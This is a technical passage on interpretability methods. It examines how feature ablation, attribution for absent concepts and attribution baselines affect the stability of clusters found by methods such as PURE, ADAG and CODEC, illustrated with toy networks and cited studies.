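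Suppose the dominant direction is the first coordinate and the activation is (10, 0). One run might represent it as 5 × (1, 1) + 5 × (1, −1), so the second coordinates cancel. Zeroing the first feature leaves (5, −5), which makes the second coordinate wrong, although it contained no information before. Delisle and Tan tested whether this broken cancellation explains the damage. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the average damage.

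Ranking features by ablation can therefore put features specific to one autoencoder training run at the top. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. A cluster of these unmatched features could pass an ablation test with a large effect and then disappear when the researcher retrained the autoencoder. The two Gemma-2 models, whose variance was less concentrated, didn't have this problem.

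Changing the type of ablation helped in GPT-2 but not in Pythia-1.4B. When Delisle and Tan replaced the values of active features with other nonzero values that the same features take, 83 per cent of GPT-2's top 50 had a match in another run, compared with only 27.5 per cent of Pythia-1.4B's.

They propose two remedies. The first, called bypass, removes the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and adds it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features with a match from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent, but it requires retraining the autoencoder. The second excludes features that point even slightly along the dominant direction, without repairing the autoencoder. It discards less than 4 per cent of features, and 77.5 to 96 per cent of the new top 50 had a match, but it could exclude a useful feature. In GPT-2, the average effect of the top features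 also fell to about a seventh of its former size, so most of the apparent importance had come from the excluded features.

### Concepts that are absent

A network can also use the absence of a feature as evidence. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a simple example with two classes of images. Only images in class 1 contained a green pixel, and both classes had a similar number of other coloured pixels. The network's score for class 2 rose with red and blue pixels and fell sharply if there was a green one, so it recognised class 2 partly by the absence of green.

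A simplified version of that score is y = r − 5g, where r measures red and blue and g measures green. On a class 2 image with r = 4 and g = 0, gradient times activation gives the vector (4, 0). The green entry is zero because the gradient of −5 is multiplied by an activation of zero. Zeroing the green unit changes nothing either, because it is already zero. Attribution and ablation therefore both assign green no importance for class 2, which is wrong because any green would lower the score. Hesse and colleagues found the same with integrated gradients, which highlighted only the non-green pixels.

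Their remedy is to compute the class 2 attributions on images from class 1. With r = 4 and g = 1, the vector is (4, −5), and the negative score shows that green lowers y. Replacing the green unit's value on a class 2 image with its value from a class 1 image would also show this, because y would fall from 4 to −1. The extra attributions roughly doubled the computation in one of their experiments, and more classes require more computation.

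The effect also occurs outside toy networks, in VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet. Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each channel in the last layer before the classifier and pasted a patch into a corner of each image. A random patch lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while a patch chosen because it suppressed the channel lowered it to 0.94.

Absence also matters for planted shortcuts, because when a tag appears mostly in one class, its absence is evidence for the other. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on skin images in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch and no malignant one did. When they added a patch to malignant images, the network misclassified all of them. Training it not to use the patch as evidence for "benign" raised accuracy on those images to 17 per cent. Also penalising the patch's negative attribution for "malignant"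 raised it to 43 per cent.

They conclude that this second method removes the bias, because average accuracy on images without patches matched that of a network trained without the shortcut. But the repaired network still classified 88 per cent of malignant images correctly without a patch and only 43 per cent with one, so it evidently still used the patch. An experimenter who only tests clean images or only zeroes the tag's units could miss this. The ablation test should also insert the tag's activations into clean images of the other class and measure how far that class's score falls.

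## Changing the attribution method and its baseline

Two attribution methods can give the same unit different scores on the same image. A cluster that reflects a real mechanism should usually survive a change from one reasonable method to another. Repeating the clustering with the second method's scores tests whether it does.

### Comparing two clusterings

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the network, the attribution target, the layer, the examples and the number of clusters k.
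2. Compute the attribution vectors with the original method and cluster them.
3. Compute them again with another method or baseline, and cluster them with the same algorithm.
4. Compare the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones.

Suppose both methods divide 100 images into two clusters of 50. If 10 images switch clusters, five in each direction, the index is 0.64. If 20 switch, it is 0.35.

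Keeping the examples fixed is easy for PURE, which picks its 100 images by activation before it computes any attributions. It is harder for ADAG, which keeps only the neurons with high enough attribution scores, so changing the method also changes which neurons are clustered. The experimenter can compute the index on the neurons that both methods keep, and report how many there are. CODEC's modes overlap, so the index doesn't apply to them. The experimenter can instead pair each mode from the first method with the mode from the second whose loadings correlate with it most strongly across images.

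Changing the examples at the same time can make a method look less stable than it is. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares how pairs of features rank by importance across 50 models trained with different random seeds. The ranking was unstable for 37 per cent of pairs when each model had its own split of the data, but for 23 per cent when all the models shared one split.

### Other reasons for clusters to change

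A low index doesn't necessarily mean the attribution method caused the change. k-means starts from random centre points, so it may give different clusters each time. A slightly different set of images may also change the result. The experimenter should measure these effects separately. The figures in this table are invented.

| What changes | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Random starting points of k-means | 0.96 |
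| Images (two random samples of 80, compared on the images they share) | 0.85 |
| Number of clusters, from two to three | 0.62 |
| Attribution method | 0.58 |
| Cluster labels, shuffled at random | 0.00 |

Here, the method has a much larger effect than the starting points or the choice of images. If the second row were 0.60 instead, the clusters would be unstable even with a single method, and comparing methods would add little. Subtracting one index from another doesn't give the method's share of the change, because the effects aren't additive. It is better to repeat the comparison between methods on many random samples of the images and report the range. *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) also uses the adjusted Rand index to compare clusters from different subsamples, although it doesn't cluster attributions.

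Clusters that are stable across random seeds may still change with the attribution method. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) makes this distinction for methods that trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Two of these methods gave fairly consistent rankings across seeds and checkpoints, with stability scores of 0.85 and 0.80, but they can still disagree with each other.

The experimenter can also retrain the network with a new seed and compare how the two networks cluster the same images. Clusters of hidden units can't be compared this way, because a unit in one network has no fixed counterpart in another.

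Broad groups may change less under retraining than individual scores do. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compares four training runs for each of several networks that plan delivery routes. The most important stop was the same in only about half of the pairs of runs. The most important family of features matched in 95 to 99 per cent of pairs for one type of network, but in about 63 per cent for some others.

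### What to compare the index with

The simplest null comparison shuffles the cluster labels of one grouping. For 100 images in two equal clusters, a shuffled grouping rarely has an index above 0.05. Almost any two attribution methods will have a higher index than that, so passing this test shows only that the methods have something in common.

The methods can agree perfectly even when there are no distinct groups. In the toy network A = ReLU(u1 + u2), suppose the tag varies smoothly in strength, so that the attribution vectors fill a line. Input times gradient and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give identical vectors in this case, so k-means splits the line in the same place both times and the index is 1.

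A more demanding null shuffles each unit's scores separately across the images, using the same shuffles for both methods. This preserves how closely the methods agree on each score but breaks up the combinations of units that would make up a mechanism. If the index is just as high after the shuffle, similar scores alone can explain the agreement. For the line of vectors, the index is 1 before and after. The same is true when the tag is either fully present or absent, even though the groups are then real, so failing to beat this null isn't evidence for or against a cluster.

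Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, use a related null for concepts. They find an activation vector for a concept such as "striped", then repeatedly shuffle the labels that mark which images show the concept and find the vector again. They accept the original vector only if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled versions separate the images as well. This checks whether the layer encodes the concept, and has no direct bearing on clusters.

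### How the baseline changes a cluster

Changing the baseline is a good way to start because its effect on the vectors is easy to calculate. For an image with unit values xᵢ and gradients gᵢ, moving the baseline of input times gradient from 0 to b gives

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × gᵢ = xᵢgᵢ − bᵢgᵢ

Changing the baseline by b subtracts b times the gradient from each attribution vector. If the gradients are the same for every image, all the vectors shift by the same amount and the distances between them don't change, so k-means with Euclidean distance gives the same clusters. Cosine similarity can change because it depends on the angles between the vectors, measured from the origin.

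In the toy network, both gradients are 1 on every image that activates A. The table adds a third image with a faint shape and a full tag, u = (0.5, 2), and moves the baseline to (0, 2).

| Image | Vector with baseline (0, 0) | Vector with baseline (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | (2, 0) | (2, −2) |
| Tagged | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Tagged with faint shape | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 0) |

With either baseline, the third image is 2.5 from the clean image and 0.5 from the tagged one, so k-means groups it with the tagged image. But changing the baseline raises its cosine similarity to the clean image from 0.24 to 0.71. Its similarity to the tagged image, previously 0.97, becomes undefined because the tagged image's vector is now zero. A method based on cosine similarity, such as ADAG, could therefore move the third image to the clean cluster even though the network has not changed.

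When all the attribution vectors shift together, the experimenter can remove the problem by subtracting their average from each one before computing similarities.

Moving the baseline can also change the k-means clusters if the gradients differ between images, as they can when the output's sensitivity to one unit depends on what else is in the image. For two images x and y, moving the baseline changes the difference between their scores by −bᵢ(gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(y)).

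| Image | Unit's value | Gradient | Score with baseline 0 | Score with baseline 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Q | 6 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With a baseline of 0, k-means groups P with Q, but with a baseline of 2, it groups P with R. Neither result is wrong, because P and Q receive equal credit compared with a unit that is off, and P and R both have the unit at its reference value.

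### Comparisons that cannot fail

The calculation also shows that some stability tests guarantee agreement. If PURE attributes a neuron's activation to a layer that feeds the neuron directly, the gradients are the neuron's weights, which are the same on every image that activates it. Any fixed baseline will therefore give the same k-means clusters, so their stability is not evidence that they are real.

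For the neuron A = ReLU(u1 + u2 − 1), switching from gradient times activation to integrated gradients with a zero baseline can change k-means clusters but not clusters based on cosine similarity. For an image with u = (2, 0), gradient times activation gives the vector (2, 0), while integrated gradients gives (1, 0), because the neuron is off for the first half of the path. For u = (4, 0), the vectors are (4, 0) and (3, 0). Integrated gradients shortens the vectors by different factors but keeps their directions, and cosine similarity depends only on direction.

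| Change | k-means with straight-line distance | Clustering by cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| New fixed baseline, equal gradients | Cannot change | Can change |
| New fixed baseline, unequal gradients | Can change | Can change |
| Gradient times activation to integrated gradients with a zero baseline, for a neuron fed directly by the layer | Can change | Cannot change |
| ε-rule to input times gradient, in a ReLU network | Cannot change | Cannot change |

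An experimenter should therefore choose a change that could alter the clusters. For PURE, they could attribute to a layer further down, where the gradients differ between images.

### Producing a chosen attribution

Kindermans and colleagues showed early on how arbitrary the baseline can be. They trained a network on handwritten digits and made a second network that takes the same images with a constant pattern m added to each. To cancel the pattern, they changed each first-layer neuron's bias from c to c − w · m, where w is the neuron's weights. The two networks make the same predictions and have the same gradients.

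Input times gradient still gives different results for the two networks, because it multiplies the gradient by x + m instead of x. This has the same effect as moving the first network's baseline to −m. For any single image, it is possible to choose a pattern that produces almost any attribution ŝ:

m = ŝ/g − x

Here g is the gradient, and the division is pixel by pixel. The second network's attribution is then (x + m) × g = ŝ wherever g isn't zero. Kindermans and colleagues used a drawing of a cat as ŝ. They limited the pattern to values between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible, and a cat still appeared in the heatmap for the digit.

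Integrated gradients had the same weakness with some baselines. When Kindermans and colleagues shifted every pixel by −1, the heatmap changed with a baseline of zero but not with a black image as the baseline, because the value for black shifted too. Adding a chequered pattern to the pixels instead changed the heatmaps for both baselines. Their results concern heatmaps, but the same manipulation works on hidden units. If we add 2 to u2 in the toy network and change the formula to A = ReLU(u1 + u2 − 2), the network still computes the same function. The clean and tagged vectors change from (2, 0) and (0, 2) to (2, 2) and (0, 4), and their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.71.

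A zero baseline is easier to defend for ReLU units, since zero means the unit is off. For a unit that is never zero in practice, zero is no more natural a baseline than any other value.

### Choosing a baseline

Research on baselines mostly concerns heatmaps and scores for single inputs. It helps explain what different baselines measure, but it doesn't show which one gives the best clusters. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical review, describes the baseline as defining what it means for a feature to be absent. A zero baseline can fail because a black pixel is itself a feature of an image. The path from zero to the image can also pass through unnatural inputs, as in the previous section.

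Using the average image as the baseline avoids an arbitrary zero, but the average may be an unnatural input too. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns about this for models of physical systems, where the average state may never occur. The same problem arises when the data form clusters, because the average falls between them. In the toy network with equal numbers of clean and tagged images, the average is (1, 1), an image with half a tag. With this baseline, the vectors become (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so their cosine similarity falls from 0 to −1 and the two images look like opposites instead of unrelated.

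Another approach, expected gradients, averages attributions over many baselines drawn from the data. According to *FRInGe* (2026), this reduces the dependence on any one baseline. For a linear network, however, averaging over baselines gives the same vectors as using the average baseline, so the problem with cosine similarity remains.

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that a neutral baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where the network has no preference between classes. Their algorithm finds points on the boundary and selects one as each input's baseline. They tested it on synthetic data and did not cluster the results. Because each image gets its own baseline, the attribution vectors no longer all shift by the same amount, and k-means clusters can change even when the gradients are equal. The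 method also needs a decision boundary, which a hidden neuron's activation doesn't provide, so it suits SpRAy better than PURE.

Comparisons of several baselines haven't identified a single best choice. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) evaluates heatmaps for 500 ImageNet images using DiffID, a score where higher is better. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.16 with a zero baseline, 0.27 with an average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the image. The paper's own method, which follows a different path from the baseline to the image, varied only between 0.31 and 0.35.

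*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares twelve baselines and finds that their effects depend on the network. On one measure of heatmap quality, uniform random noise did better than all five constant baselines for the network EVA-02, but worse than all five for ResNet-101.

For a planted shortcut, the same image without the tag is usually the most informative baseline and the best source of replacement values for an ablation. But each clean image is its own baseline, so its attributions are all zero, and they cannot reveal different mechanisms among the clean images.

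### Stability depends on the network and the method

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that a single attribution method cannot show that a network has stable explanations in general. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's heatmaps before and after fine-tuning. Their stability score is the area highlighted in both heatmaps divided by the area highlighted in either. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning.

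| Network | Stability with LayerCAM | Stability with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

InceptionV3 was the most stable network under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 was the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, although ResNet50V2 came last under both methods. The scores compare heatmaps from the same method at two points in training, so they don't measure how closely the two methods agree on any image. They don't involve clusters either, but the argument still applies to them, since an experimenter who uses only one method cannot tell whether the clusters' stability comes from the network or from the method.

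A stable method can also be wrong. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, study methods with random steps, such as SHAP, which estimates a feature's average effect when the features are added in every possible order. They ran each method 50 times on each example and measured how far apart the distributions of two features' scores were:

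d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

If one feature's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and another's between 1 and 3, the distance d between the two distributions is 1 − 0.5/1.5, or 0.67. A method's stability is the largest number of top-ranked features whose distributions are all at least a chosen distance apart. Conti and colleagues also included a method that assigns random scores, to show what an uninformative ranking looks like.

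On two of the four datasets, SHAP gave almost identical scores every time, so its features were perfectly separated. Gradient times activation has no random steps, so it would do equally well on this measure even if its scores were misleading. The measure is therefore more useful for testing random parts of the procedure, such as baseline sampling in expected gradients, than for comparing attribution methods.

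Attribution vectors can also vary smoothly instead of forming stable groups. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) fitted 10,000 logistic regression models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, varying how strongly training penalised large weights. The most and least penalised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but gave the highest scores to different genes. The attribution vectors changed gradually between these extremes, so Bensmail avoids calling the two ends clusters.

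The study also shows a risk of averaging attributions. For 43 of 50 simulated researchers who averaged the scores over many models, the resulting list of 50 genes combined the two extremes more fully than any model they had fitted. Averaging over baselines could likewise produce a cluster that doesn't appear with any single baseline, so it helps to cluster the vectors for each baseline separately as well.

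### What the clustering papers varied

The developers of the clustering methods have tested some of their choices, but not whether a different attribution method would give the same clusters. Melander and colleagues came closest by computing CODEC's contributions with gradient times activation, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions over noisy copies of the input. They also varied the attribution target. In each case, the contributions were concentrated in fewer places than the activations.

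That result doesn't show that the methods would produce the same modes, because contributions can be equally concentrated but credit different units, as the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) do. To compare the methods, the supplement shows only maps of contributions, and the main analysis takes its modes from integrated gradients alone. Melander and colleagues also found modes for another target, the difference between the two highest class scores. They report how well those modes reconstruct the contributions, but not whether the modes match the original ones.

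They did compare modes when they changed the autoencoder. In four layers of ResNet-50, they varied the random seed and five other settings. For each ImageNet class, they summed all the modes whose correlation with the class was above 0.2 and compared the result with that from the standard setup. Different seeds gave nearly identical sums. Changing the threshold had a moderate effect, and having only as many modes as channels made the sums less stable in later layers.

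Adding the modes together makes this test easier to pass. One autoencoder might find the modes (2, 0) and (0, 2), while another finds two copies of (1, 1). Both pairs sum to (2, 2), but only the first separates the two units. For the class "black widow", the number of correlated modes varied between settings, although the totals stayed similar. The results are good evidence that CODEC consistently finds which channels matter for a class, but weaker evidence that it divides them into the same modes each time.

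Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to a model of the retina and clustered its output cells by the modes that drove them. The three clusters were consistent whether the modes came from the first or the second layer. This tests cluster stability, but it changes the layer instead of the attribution method. Each model had at most 17 output cells, so the clusters were small.

Testing CODEC with a second attribution method would take fairly little time. Computing attributions for all 16 layers and 50,000 images took Melander and colleagues about 4.1 hours with integrated gradients and 1.3 hours with a simpler method that multiplies activations by normalised gradients. Training an autoencoder took three to seven minutes per layer.

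Arora and colleagues varied how ADAG measures similarity and clusters the neurons, but they used one attribution method, RelP, throughout. RelP is a form of relevance propagation that treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier. They scored the quality of each clustering separately, which doesn't show whether two algorithms put the same neurons together, since clusterings with similar scores could be very different.

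Dreyer and colleagues also used only one attribution method in their experiments with PURE. The evaluation of PCX compared several, but it measured how well each recovered known animal classes. Two methods can get the same score on this test but make mistakes on different images.

*Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020), an earlier study of SpRAy, follows part of the procedure. It compares clusters of heatmaps with clusters made from the heatmaps and images together, keeping the random seed, preprocessing and number of clusters fixed. However, it compares them by eye and doesn't change the attribution method. Two of the four clusters made from heatmaps alone had only 14 and 4 images.

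No published study appears to have measured how closely clusters of images, activations or units agree across attribution methods, so it is unknown how much the clusters in these papers depend on the method used.

### Methods that agree on a misleading cluster

If someone did run this test and found high agreement, the methods might still share a bias. Consider a network that detects whether a pixel is lit and ignores its colour:

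y = min(1, red + green + blue)

A white pixel (1, 1, 1) and a blue pixel (0, 0, 1) both give an output of 1. With a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) to the white pixel and (0, 0, 1) to the blue one. SHAP gives the same scores with the same baseline. For the white pixel, whichever colour is added first raises the output to 1, so each gets a third of the credit. For the blue pixel, red and green are already at their baseline, so they get no credit.

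Both methods would therefore separate white digits from blue ones, and the adjusted Rand index would be 1. Changing a digit from white to blue never changes the output, but a researcher could easily conclude from these clusters that the network treats blue as a shortcut. The attributions do reflect a real difference, since three colour channels support the output for white digits and only one does for blue digits, but this difference is not evidence that colour affects the prediction.

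Comparing more methods with a black baseline might not reveal the mistake, but recolouring the digits would.

### Mechanisms that only one method detects

Low agreement doesn't prove that a cluster is false either. Suppose the saturated output from the previous section, y = min(1, u1 + u2), now receives u = (2, 0) for clean images and (0, 2) for tagged ones. Gradient times activation gives every image the vector (0, 0), so k-means can't separate the two groups. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives (1, 0) for clean images and (0, 1) for tagged ones, which k-means separates perfectly.

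Zeroing u2 lowers the output from 1 to 0 on the tagged images and leaves it at 1 on the clean ones, so the network uses different units for the two groups. A rule that accepts only clusters found by both methods would still reject these two clusters. When methods disagree, the experimenter should ablate the units suggested by each clustering instead of discarding every unstable cluster.

A mechanism can also be visible in the attributions with only one choice of baseline. In the earlier example y = r − 5g, a zero baseline gave the class 2 image the attribution vector (4, 0), which hides the effect of green. A baseline of (0, 1), in which green is present, gives (4, 5).

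When attribution methods disagree, a test case with a known answer can help decide between them. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, but colour was irrelevant to the task. TCAV, which uses the gradient at a single point, indicated a significant effect of colour in two of the three layers. Their own method, which combines TCAV with integrated gradients, gave colour a score close to zero with a black baseline. The second result is much more plausible, because the network judged orientation almost perfectly and colour was unrelated to orientation in the training data. These scores were for named concepts, but a planted tag can settle a disagreement between clusterings in the same way. If the network relies on the tag and only one method's clusters separate the tagged images, the other method has missed a real mechanism.
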